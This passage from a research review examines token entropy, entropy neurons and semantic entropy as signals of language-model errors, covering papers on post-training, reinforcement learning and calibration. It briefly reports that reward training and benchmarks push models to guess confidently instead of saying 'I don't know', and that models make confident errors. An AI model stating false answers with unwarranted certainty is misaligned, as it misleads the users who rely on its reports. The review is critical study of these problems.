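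Some caution in predicting repetition makes sense in ordinary text, because a later "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may introduce someone else. One of the six neurons is active mainly during the first few repeated tokens, when copying is least certain to be right. The neurons may implement a rule that suits typical text but adds too much entropy when the repetition is exact.

### Answers copied from a document

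The same rule could cause false alarms when a model answers from documents in its prompt, because correct answers are often copied from them. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested this with open models in *INTRYGUE*. On correct answers that relied heavily on copying, ablating the five strongest induction heads raised both entropy and loss more than ablating random heads did. Ablating the induction heads also tended to make the entropy neurons less active. In a separate test, ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons hardly changed it. Induction heads thus lower entropy overall, but they also activate neurons that raise it.

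Kuleshova and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the entropy by a number that is low when the induction heads are active. On questions answered from web passages, the highest token entropy in an answer detected unsupported statements with an AUROC of 0.65 for Llama 2 7B and 0.62 for Llama 2 13B. The correction raised these to 0.72 and 0.73. On news summaries by Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.60 with or without the correction.

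These gains do not prove that the correction removes an artifact. The activity of the induction heads alone predicted unsupported statements with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73, so multiplying by it may help simply because it adds a second predictor. A more direct test would hold the entropy neurons at their average activation and check whether the resulting entropy detects errors better.

### An experiment that could decide

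Neuroscience distinguishes first-order accounts of confidence, in which it comes from the same signals that drive the decision, from second-order accounts, in which it also draws on separate signals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies this distinction to the confidence that models state in words. Token entropy looks like a first-order measure because it comes from the probabilities that determine the next token. Such a test should check whether entropy neurons respond to information about reliability that is missing from the rest of the logits. If they do, entropy also has a second-order part.

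To find out, researchers could run a model twice over text with known continuations, once intact and once with its entropy neurons fixed at their average values. They would group positions that have almost the same probabilities in the second run, to match the evidence for the top few tokens. Within each group, they would compare how often the top token is wrong when the intact neurons raise entropy a lot and when they raise it little. If errors are more common where the neurons raise entropy more, the size of the increase contains information about errors. If accuracy is the same, the extra entropy is an artifact.

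The answer may depend on the kind of text, so the test should include exact repetition and answers copied from documents as well as ordinary prose. It should use the same neurons for every kind of text, since choosing them separately for each could favour neurons that happen to predict errors there.

The same design could show whether post-training changes how models use these neurons. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-2-7B. They found largely the same entropy neurons in both versions of each model, and concluded that these neurons can't account for the difference in confidence between the versions. Overlap alone is weak evidence for this, because the same neurons can act differently in two models. In the GPT-2 experiments, for example, the same three neurons stood out even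 after removing normalisation had disabled them.

Research published in 2025 and 2026 has extended the work on entropy neurons, but mostly to small or older models. The largest model in these experiments has 13 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether the leading systems of 2025–2026 rescale their logits in this way. Finding candidate neurons requires only the weights of the last layer and the unembedding matrix, which are public for many large open models. Testing what the neurons do also requires running the model and changing their activations, which outsiders cannot do with systems available only through a commercial interface.

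## Lower entropy on the model's own text

A post-trained language model has lower token entropy when it continues its own answer than when it processes text from elsewhere. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) report a three- to fourfold difference across several model families and sizes. Researchers already knew that post-training lowers entropy in general, but this drop depends on context and is largest when the model is in the assistant's role and the preceding text is its own.

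For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median token entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. A threshold of 1 nat would flag more than half of the web tokens and almost none of the model's own. But the two kinds of text differ in format and subject as well as author. The web text had no chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An explanation of vaccines, whoever writes it, may also be more predictable than a random web page.

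### Five models, the same 20 questions

Asvin G. and Lindsey held the subject fixed by having five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. The models were Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. They then ran Llama over all the answers and averaged its token entropy, presenting each answer as an assistant turn, as a user turn and without a template.

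Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant turn. The assistant format also lowered entropy by itself. The base version of Llama showed no comparable gap on the same texts, and the format had only a modest effect on the base model's entropy. However, the base model had not written any of these texts, so this control doesn't show how a base model responds to its own text.

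Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama's answers are just easier to predict, for example because they contain more stock phrases. They ran each of the five models over the answers of all five, in the assistant format, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If only the text mattered, all five would have had their lowest entropy on the same model's answers.

An imaginary case with two models shows what such a design can separate (in nats):

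| Author of the text | Entropy of model A | Entropy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A's text is easier, with an average of 0.45 against 0.60, and A is the more confident model, but neither fact explains why each model does best on its own text. The advantage for own text is 0.25 nats, calculated by adding the two mixed cases, subtracting the two matched ones and halving the result. Any constant difference between the texts or between the models cancels out.

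The design does not hold the facts in the answers fixed, though. Llama's answer about the French Revolution uses dates and names that Llama has learned, but Qwen's may include a date that Llama hasn't learned. Llama's higher entropy at that point would then reflect missing knowledge. Having a third model paraphrase Llama's answers while keeping every fact would show how much of the gap comes from wording. The formatting result doesn't have this problem because the text was identical in all three formats.

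Asvin G. and Lindsey also told all five models to answer as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. With Llama alone, they generated answers under eight personas and measured the model's entropy on each answer under all eight. Entropy was lowest when the answer was generated and measured under the same persona, and lowest of all when that persona was the default assistant. Llama's weights were the same throughout, so differences in what it had learned cannot explain why the same text had a different entropy under another persona.

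### Model size and training stage

The advantage for own text grew with model size, from close to zero (and sometimes slightly negative) at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Each size class contained only two or three models, partly from different families, so size was not the only difference. Because the small models showed little or no advantage, authorship alone can't account for a factor of three to four at every size.

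OLMo-3's developers released the 32-billion-parameter model at several stages of training, which makes it possible to compare them. The base model's entropy was about the same on its own text as on other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the first stage of post-training, the model had lower entropy on its own text in the assistant turn but higher entropy on it in the other two formats. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, made entropy lower on the model's own text in all three formats. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards then widened the gap, most of all outside the assistant turn.

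The first two stages train on a fixed set of texts, so a model doesn't need to train on its own output to have lower entropy on it. Asvin G. and Lindsey find this surprising and have no full explanation. The base model's result is less certain than the others because they compared its text only with text by other models and did not run all the pairs. If a base model's answers are rambling and hard to predict, that could hide any such effect.

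### Appending a single token

One possible mechanism is that the model narrows its next-token distribution when recent tokens had low surprise (negative log-probability). Text by another author contains more surprising tokens, so the model's entropy would stay higher there.

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by changing one token at a time:

1. Take a fixed context and compute the model's next-token distribution $P$, with entropy $H$.
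2. Append one token $w$ from a chosen rank in that distribution. Its surprise is $S = -\ln P(w)$.
3. Compute the entropy $H'$ of the distribution for the following token.
4. Repeat with tokens from 20 ranks, from the most likely to much less likely ones.

The context stays the same, so only the appended token can cause differences in $H'$. With $\Delta H = H' - H$, the results roughly followed a straight line:

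$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The expected surprise of a token drawn from $P$ is $H$. The fraction on the right therefore measures how much more surprising the token was than expected, and it averages zero over tokens that the model samples at temperature 1. The intercept $\beta$ is the relative change in entropy after a token that is as surprising as expected.

The slope $a$ was similar for the post-trained model in chat format, the same model on web text and the base model on web text. The intercept $\beta$ was close to zero in both web conditions but strongly negative in chat format. Suppose the entropy $H$ is 1 nat, $a$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is −0.3. A token with the expected surprise of 1 nat then lowers the entropy to 0.7 nats, while a token with a surprise of 2.5 nats leaves it at 1. With an intercept of zero, the same two tokens would give entropies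 of 1 and 1.3 nats.

So the response to surprise exists before post-training, and it can build up over a text. When the base model continued web passages at a temperature of 1, its entropy stayed roughly constant. At lower temperatures, it mostly picked tokens that were less surprising than expected, and its entropy fell as the text went on.

The negative intercept may not come from chat formatting alone. In the chat condition, the researchers appended the token at the end of the prompt, where an answer begins, while the other contexts were web passages. They could have separated the effect of the template from the effect of the position by putting web passages inside a chat template.

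### Decoding entropy and changing it

Hidden states can contain information that the model doesn't use, so Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a causal intervention for both surprise and entropy. The earlier probe studies lacked this control.

The researchers sorted Llama's hidden states into bins by how surprising the latest token was and averaged the states in each bin. The averages formed an ordered curve, so the amount of surprise can be decoded from the hidden state. Sorting by the entropy of the next prediction gave a similar curve. They then steered the model by adding vectors to its hidden states to push them towards a chosen bin.

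Pushing towards high-surprise bins raised the entropy of the output and pushing towards low-surprise bins lowered it, by roughly the difference between the bins. Pushing towards the entropy bins had almost no effect. Over bins from 0 to 0.93 nats, the output entropy moved by 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. The slopes were 0.011 and 0.035, compared with 1 for a direction that fully controlled entropy.

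A probe could therefore read the model's entropy accurately from directions that hardly influence it. But steering on surprise covered layers 0 to 39 of the model's 80, while steering on entropy covered only layers 4 to 20, though with a stronger push. The weak effect of steering on entropy does not rule out control of entropy in later layers, such as the last one, where the entropy neurons of GPT-2 and other models act.

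The directions also depended on who wrote the text. At layer 21, the post-trained model's directions on web text mostly resembled the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for all but one quantity. On the post-trained model's own answers, the similarities were negative, between −0.06 and −0.38. In another control, the researchers kept the model and chat format fixed and replaced only the assistant's turns with text by a small Qwen model. The directions on this text were still nearly perpendicular to those on the model's own answers. A linear probe trained on text the model didn't write may therefore fail to measure the same quantity while the model is writing.

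### A topic chosen before the first word

Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 completions of the prompt "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and of seven similar prompts about sports, inventions and other subjects, at a temperature of 1. For all eight, the post-trained model named fewer topics than the base model and picked its most common topic more often. (They call this spread "semantic entropy", but they measure it over topics, not over clusters of answers with the same meaning.) The narrower choice isn't evidence of knowledge, because almost any food would be a good answer.

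If the model settles on a topic before it starts writing, an opening on another topic should raise its entropy. The researchers paired each open prompt with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They took the first few words of the model's most likely answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is". They then began the answer to each prompt with these words, a technique called prefilling, and let the model continue ten times.

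Over tokens 6 to 300, the post-trained model had higher entropy after the open prompt in every domain, although the opening was its own wording and the topic was haggis in both conditions. The base model showed the reverse pattern. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two conditions for the post-trained model, but the paper's figure and the surrounding argument support the direction stated here.) This reversal makes it unlikely that open prompts simply lead to less predictable text. A further check would be to use an opening about the food the model would have picked anyway, which should not raise entropy.

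Llama can also say whether someone else wrote the opening of its answer, but apparently through a different mechanism. The researchers told it at the start to answer the question and then judge whether someone had prefilled its opening. After the answer but before the verdict, they replaced the stored attention data for the user's prompt with data from the paired prompt. For example, when an answer to "Think of a food" began with the inserted words "Haggis is", they substituted the data for "Describe haggis". In the five domains tested, the probability that the model called its answer prefilled started between 0.56 and 0.99, then fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse swap could make the model wrongly report prefilling in all eight domains. The part of the change along the surprise and entropy directions did not affect the verdict, and the rest reproduced the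 full effect. A model's stated opinion about who wrote a text and a measurement of its entropy therefore can't substitute for each other.

### Matching the format and the author

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) independently found the formatting effect. Token entropy over the first 50 tokens of the responses to 128 instructions was lower with a chat template than with the bare instruction. Replacing the template with the plain words "user" and "assistant" restored only part of the variety in the outputs.

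The same paper shows that this narrowing does not track what a model can do. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and gave the same weights test questions with and without the template. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Test | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 39.4 | 23.9 |
| WebQuestions, short factual answers | 3.5 | 8.9 |

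The template made the model's responses less varied on all six question and story tasks where differences in meaning were measured. Yet accuracy hardly changed on one test, rose on another and fell on a third. So a drop in entropy caused by a template is weak evidence that the model knows more.

Entropy comparisons therefore need to keep the template, role and authorship the same. If a researcher tests a base model on plain prompts and its post-trained version in a chat template, the difference in entropy reflects both the training and the format. If one model scores the answers of several, its own answers will tend to look the most certain. A fairer comparison would use a scoring model that wrote none of the answers, or have every model score every model's answers and then remove the advantage for own text, as in the two-model example.

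### Certainty about words and about answers

A model can really be more certain of its own next words, so its lower entropy on them may not be an artifact. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with human feedback gave the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on their own text, while base models stayed well below 0.7 on theirs. On text by people, the feedback-trained models were about as uncertain as base models, or slightly more so. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 responses to the same prompt, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 of them on average. They argue that a system that writes long, coherent texts has to make its future output predictable to itself.

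As a claim about words, this is correct. A model that samples at a temperature of 1 and gives a token a probability of 0.9 will write that token nine times out of ten. But someone who uses entropy to check a drug dose wants to know whether the dose is right. The two kinds of certainty separate most clearly when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Let $R$ be the reasoning, $A$ the answer and $x$ the question. Then

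$$H(A \mid x) = H(A \mid R, x) + I(A; R \mid x)$$

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's chains of reasoning conclude that an object is 3 inches long, 40 per cent conclude that it is 2 inches long, and the model is certain of its answer after each chain. The entropy of the answer is then zero after any one chain but 0.67 nats across chains, all of it in the second term. Token entropy at the end of a single response does not include that term.

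Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this with models that answer questions about images. They compared mean token entropy over the final answer with agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. These are the prediction–rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random:

| Questions | Entropy, no reasoning | Entropy, with reasoning | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, with reasoning |
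|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.413 | 0.171 | 0.345 | 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.107 | 0.434 |
| OK-VQA | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
| Pet breeds | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.525 | 0.264 |

Entropy became a worse guide to errors on all four sets, even where reasoning made the answers more accurate. Agreement improved on three of them. The model's confidence in its answer tokens tended to rise whether the answer was right or wrong.

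To find the cause, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed the probabilities of the same answer. On about 3,900 OK-VQA questions, this raised the ratio for entropy from 0.071 to 0.329, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.137. Since the answers did not change, much of the signal must have been lost because the model had already written its conclusion. The ratio without any reasoning was higher still, at 0.481, so the explicit mentions were not the whole cause.

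The loss does not occur in every model. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked models whether an object appears in a photograph and measured how well answer entropy separates wrong "yes" answers from right ones. The AUROC was 0.899 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 0.492 for the version that always reasons first, but 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which also reasons. Singal attributes the difference to the models' training. The figures for the two reasoning models rest on only 34 and 35 wrong answers. For text-only models, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that reasoning makes the usual signs of false statements harder to detect.

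The lower entropy on a model's own text is therefore real certainty about the next word, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the model knows the answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not score the answers to their 20 questions for correctness, and some of the questions, such as the one about the meaning of life, have no agreed answer. Their experiments show that entropy shifts with role, format and author, but do not measure how many errors a detector would miss as a result.

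### Older models and simple prompts

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran several of their experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and they say that even the models in their wider comparisons are well behind the frontier. They have not established how a model distinguishes its own text, which could involve style, the traits of its usual persona or a comparison with its planned topic. They also do not know how the representation of surprise changes entropy.

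Their prompts were also short and simple. A model that works as an agent alternates between its own words and long stretches of other text, such as search results, files and program output. Nobody has measured how the advantage for own text behaves when the author changes every few lines. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that newer models can sometimes tell, when asked, whether they wrote a text, but in agent transcripts their answers depended partly on superficial cues such as hidden formatting tags.

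## Models that repeat one answer, right or wrong

When every sampled answer to a question means the same thing, the answers form one semantic cluster, so the semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is true or false. On a set of such questions, all the scores tie. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.5.

Ten samples from a model sometimes agree by chance. They can also agree because the model has learned a fact or a falsehood, or because post-training took probability that was spread over several answers and moved nearly all of it onto one. Only the last cause is an artifact of the distribution's shape.

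### How training for reward narrows a distribution

Suppose that for some type of question, given the model's evidence, answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and answer B is right 40 per cent of the time. Next-token training minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer, so it favours probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one favours always answering A, which gets an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.52 for sampling A and B at 0.6 and 0.4. Maximising this reward therefore reduces the entropy from 0.67 nats to zero, although the model has no more evidence than before.

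Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward a lucky guess over an "I don't know", so developers who optimise for them end up with models that guess.

Training on human preferences usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by KL divergence. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best distribution over answers $y$ to a question $x$ is

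$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same distribution. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 between two answers multiplies their odds by 7.4. That turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.92 and 0.08, and the entropy drops from 0.67 to 0.29 nats. The reward difference may reflect accuracy, but it may also reflect tone or length, or how sure the answer sounds.

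### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, then raises the probability of the tokens in better-than-average answers and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others. Token entropy quickly fell to a low level. They attribute the fall mainly to the tokens whose probability GRPO raises.

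Before this training, the model gave right answers a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. Afterwards, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model became overconfident and worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

The first conclusion is safer than the second. If every log-probability were halved, the gap would also halve, but the answers would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change. Training also changes which answers are wrong. If a model learns to solve the problems it used to be uncertain about, the remaining errors are ones to which it already assigned high probability, so the gap narrows even if training doesn't distort the scores.

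Runs that differed only in an added entropy term give better evidence. Jin and colleagues found that rewarding low entropy worsened overconfidence, while rewarding high entropy reduced it. The four runs ranked in the same order by overconfidence as by entropy collapse.

Another run shows that the model could get better at mathematics without lower entropy. Training rewarded entropy whenever it fell below its starting value, which kept it fluctuating around that value. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems still rose, and ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 made entropy rise during training instead of fall. Much of a trained model's entropy therefore depends on its developers' choices that have little to do with what it has learned. All these results come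 from one model with 7 billion parameters.

### Base models whose agreement matches their accuracy

Before post-training, agreement between a model's samples can be a good guide to whether its answer is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. A semantically calibrated model is right on, for example, 70 per cent of the questions where its confidence is 70 per cent.

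More than 650 evaluations covered models with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, even though next-token training never groups answers by meaning. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

The explanation starts from what a miscalibrated model would leave undone. Suppose it has 70 per cent confidence on questions where it is right 60 per cent of the time. It could multiply the probability of every string in its favourite group by 0.6/0.7 and that of all other strings by 0.4/0.3. The average loss would change by

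$$-0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.7} - 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.3} = -0.023 \text{ nats}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its loss. They assume that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word.

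They tested that condition by training a small add-on to predict the distribution directly from the question. On school mathematics, the Qwen2.5 base models that learned this task well were also better calibrated. When base models reasoned step by step, they could no longer predict their answers and became poorly calibrated. With this reasoning, the most common answer on school mathematics was almost always right but led by only a small margin, so the models were underconfident.

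The argument relies on the next-token loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. One comparison used Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version also trained with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The argument predicts this pattern, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same kind of loss as pre-training.

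When a base model answers directly, agreement between its samples measures uncertainty in a way that can be checked against accuracy, but only on average. If answers with 98 per cent agreement are correct 98 per cent of the time, two in every hundred are still confident errors, even though the model is well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Its correct answers do not follow the distribution of the training text, so even a base model may be confidently wrong there.

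### How often aligned models give a single answer

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, also used TruthfulQA to measure how often repeated sampling returns only one meaning. Liu sampled ten answers from Qwen3-14B at a temperature of 1 for each of 790 questions. All ten answers fell into a single cluster for 40 per cent of the questions when grouped by text overlap, and for 79 per cent when grouped by embeddings. At a temperature of 1.5, 38 per cent of a subset of 50 questions still had a single cluster.

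These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, with clusters formed by text overlap:

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.500 | 0.603 |
| Several clusters | 0.572 | 0.587 |
| All | 0.548 | 0.599 |

The 0.500 follows from the definition. Token entropy retains some information there because a model can spread probability over several possible words even when every sample reaches the same answer. Liu presents this as the reason to prefer token entropy for aligned models, but semantic entropy reached only 0.572 even where the answers varied (the middle row), so repetition cannot be the main reason for its poor result on this benchmark. Token entropy was also a weak predictor of errors, and in 12 of 24 topic categories it tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

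To find out whether post-training causes the repetition, Liu compared models on the first 200 questions, again by text overlap:

| Model | One cluster (per cent) | Average clusters in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0 | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, aligned | 28.5 | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.5 | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 7.87 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0 | 9.28 |
| Same, after fine-tuning on examples | 1.5 | 8.63 |
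| Same, after DPO as well (Zephyr) | 4.0 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0 | 9.46 |
| Same, after fine-tuning on examples | 0.0 | 9.02 |
| Same, after DPO and reinforcement learning (Tulu 3) | 0.5 | 9.31 |

The rate differs greatly between the two versions of Qwen3-14B, which had the same architecture and the same compression to 4 bits per weight. But the other aligned models have much lower rates than the aligned Qwen3-14B, so alignment does not generally lead to a high rate.

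The paper also attributes the repetition to DPO rather than to fine-tuning on examples, but its evidence for this is weak. In the Zephyr series, the single-cluster rate rose from three to eight questions out of 200, and the average number of clusters fell by about the same amount at each stage, 0.65 and 0.62. In the Tulu series, the average recovered after preference training. The calibration results of Nakkiran and colleagues are better evidence that DPO is the cause, although they too come from a single series of Mistral models.

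Token entropy fell less abruptly. In the Zephyr series, it averaged 1.18 nats for the base model, 1.06 after fine-tuning and 0.78 after DPO. These averages are over each model's own greedy text, and post-trained models have lower entropy on such text anyway.

### What counts as the same answer

The text-overlap rule counts the distinct pairs of adjacent characters that two answers share, divides by the number that appear in either, and merges the answers if the result is at least 0.4. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon" share 14 of 22 pairs, or 0.64, so the rule merges them. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share 4 of 27, or 0.15, so it keeps them apart. The rule therefore measures wording more than meaning. Liu regards it as conservative because it puts all the answers in a single cluster less often than embeddings do, but it can merge contradictory answers as well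 as split equivalent ones.

Different methods give very different rates:

| Model and questions | Text overlap | Entailment | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 790 questions | 40% | – | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B, 200 questions | 28.5% | 6–9% | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 200 questions | 1% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 50 questions | – | – | 78% or 92% |

Entailment, the clustering method used in the original semantic entropy, puts all of Qwen's answers to a question in one cluster less often than the other methods do. Liu argues that it separates answers that agree on the main point but add different details. This is plausible and fits the method's known weakness with dates and rounded figures. Clustering by embeddings can make the opposite mistake and group answers that disagree.

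The Mistral rows matter most for the conclusion because this model hardly ever repeats itself when measured by text overlap but nearly always does when measured by embeddings. The supposed difference between model families may therefore be largely a difference in how much they vary their wording. The paper's comparisons between base and aligned models all use text overlap, so they do not show how often a base model's answers would form a single cluster by embeddings. Without that, we cannot tell how much of the change in Qwen3-14B was a loss of different meanings.

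Two embedding models gave Mistral's rates of 78 and 92 per cent, but their cluster counts for individual questions had a correlation of only 0.03. Liu takes this as independent confirmation. It could also mean that the two methods disagree about which questions have a single answer, and a detector needs exactly that information. (Correlations are hard to interpret when most counts are one.)

In its sensitivity checks, the paper also reports that single clusters became more common as the overlap threshold rose, from 28 per cent at 0.3 to 55 per cent at 0.5. But if answers merge when their similarity reaches the threshold, raising it cannot make single clusters more common. Either the threshold works differently from the description or the figures are in the wrong order, so it is unclear how strict the rule that produced the 40 per cent figure was.

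The rate also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, raising Qwen3-14B's limit from 40 to 200 tokens lowered the rate measured by text overlap from 32 to 8 per cent. Short answers have less room to differ, and a low limit can also cut answers off before they diverge.

The AUROCs, unlike the cluster rates, depend on correctness labels. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, produced these labels, which agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers in 77 per cent of cases (Cohen's κ = 0.487, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If 77 per cent of both the "right" and the "wrong" labels were accurate, and the mistakes were unrelated to token entropy, the formula of Santilli and colleagues would correct the measured AUROC of 0.603 to about 0.69. But if the mistakes depend on how fluent or familiar an answer sounds, they could have produced part of the 0.603. With labels this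 noisy, a difference of a few hundredths between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

Repetition is also desirable when a model knows the answer. Liu's single-cluster examples include questions about what happens to a person who eats watermelon seeds and which language Cubans speak. Such questions raise the single-cluster rate without doing harm, unless the repeated answer is wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some data sets nearly half of the consistently repeated answers are wrong.

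### Using logits before normalisation

Ma and colleagues want to tell such cases apart using the overall size of the logits, which softmax removes. Logits of 12 and 11, for example, give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 1. Researchers have found that image classifiers and other networks tend to produce larger logits for inputs that resemble their training data. Ma and colleagues therefore hope that large logits indicate topics on which the model has had plenty of training.

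Their score borrows the term energy from physics and defines a token's energy as minus its logit. After sampling $n$ answers and clustering them by meaning, it gives a cluster $C$ the score

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token $t$. A low score means low uncertainty. If all ten answers fall into one cluster and their average logit is 20, the score is −20. If only three do, it is −6. The formula thus multiplies the agreement between samples by the average logit, and when agreement is complete, only the logit remains.

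The tests used Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and on Chinese factual questions. Over all questions, semantic energy's AUROCs were 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's. On questions where all answers fell into one cluster, semantic energy's AUROC ranged from 0.589 to 0.667 and averaged 0.634, compared with 0.500 for semantic entropy.

That last comparison sets a very low bar, because any score with some information about errors beats a constant. The paper uses semantic entropy as its only baseline, which leaves open whether removing the normalisation helped at all. By the softmax formula, a token's energy splits into two parts:

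$$-z = -\ln p - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first part is the token's surprisal, which any log-probability score already uses, so only the second part is new. One could test the claim by computing the AUROC of each part separately on the same answers. If average surprisal alone scored 0.63 on the single-cluster questions, the unnormalised logits would have added nothing.

There is also reason to doubt the second part. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the next-token loss, so training does not directly tie the overall level of the logits to knowledge. Ma and colleagues assume that the true normalising sum, taken over everything that could come next, is the same at every position. Entropy neurons can also shrink all the logits together, which changes both the energy and the entropy.

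Liu estimates semantic energy's AUROC on single-cluster questions at 0.565 and concludes that token entropy, at 0.603, does just as well with a single answer. The estimate is too low because Liu treats a gain of 13 percentage points as a relative gain of 13 per cent; the published average is 0.634. The two papers used different models and questions, so neither figure for semantic energy shows which score is better.

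### Errors made with high confidence

Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then put the same questions into two slightly different settings. In one, the user wrote like a child asking for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, were sitting a general-knowledge test. If the model's greedy answer was now wrong, the researchers measured its certainty by the probability of the first token, that token's lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy.

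When the line between certain and uncertain was set where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors were on the certain side. Instruction tuning made this worse. In the child setting, about a fifth of the base Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

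Any cutoff for confidence will misclassify some errors, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced confident errors in both settings. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the two sets overlapped by 27 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size. The confidence is therefore partly a stable property of the question.

The Alice and Bob setting is harder to interpret because its prompt calls Alice the smarter student and then has Bob answer. A model that gives a wrong answer may be correctly predicting Bob's mistake. Its low entropy would then accurately reflect how predictable the next words are, but wouldn't measure its certainty about the fact. The child setting has no such character, although its tone could still lead the model to write simpler and less accurate text.

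Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out falsehoods that the model always gives. *HACK* (2025) includes both those and the errors they kept, and sorts them by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is. Entropy can measure only the model's certainty, not whether it has the knowledge.

### A signal inside the model

Hidden states may supply part of the first. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, fed models TruthfulQA questions together with the benchmark's own right and wrong answers, and trained linear probes to tell the two apart from the hidden state at the last token. The table compares AUROCs:

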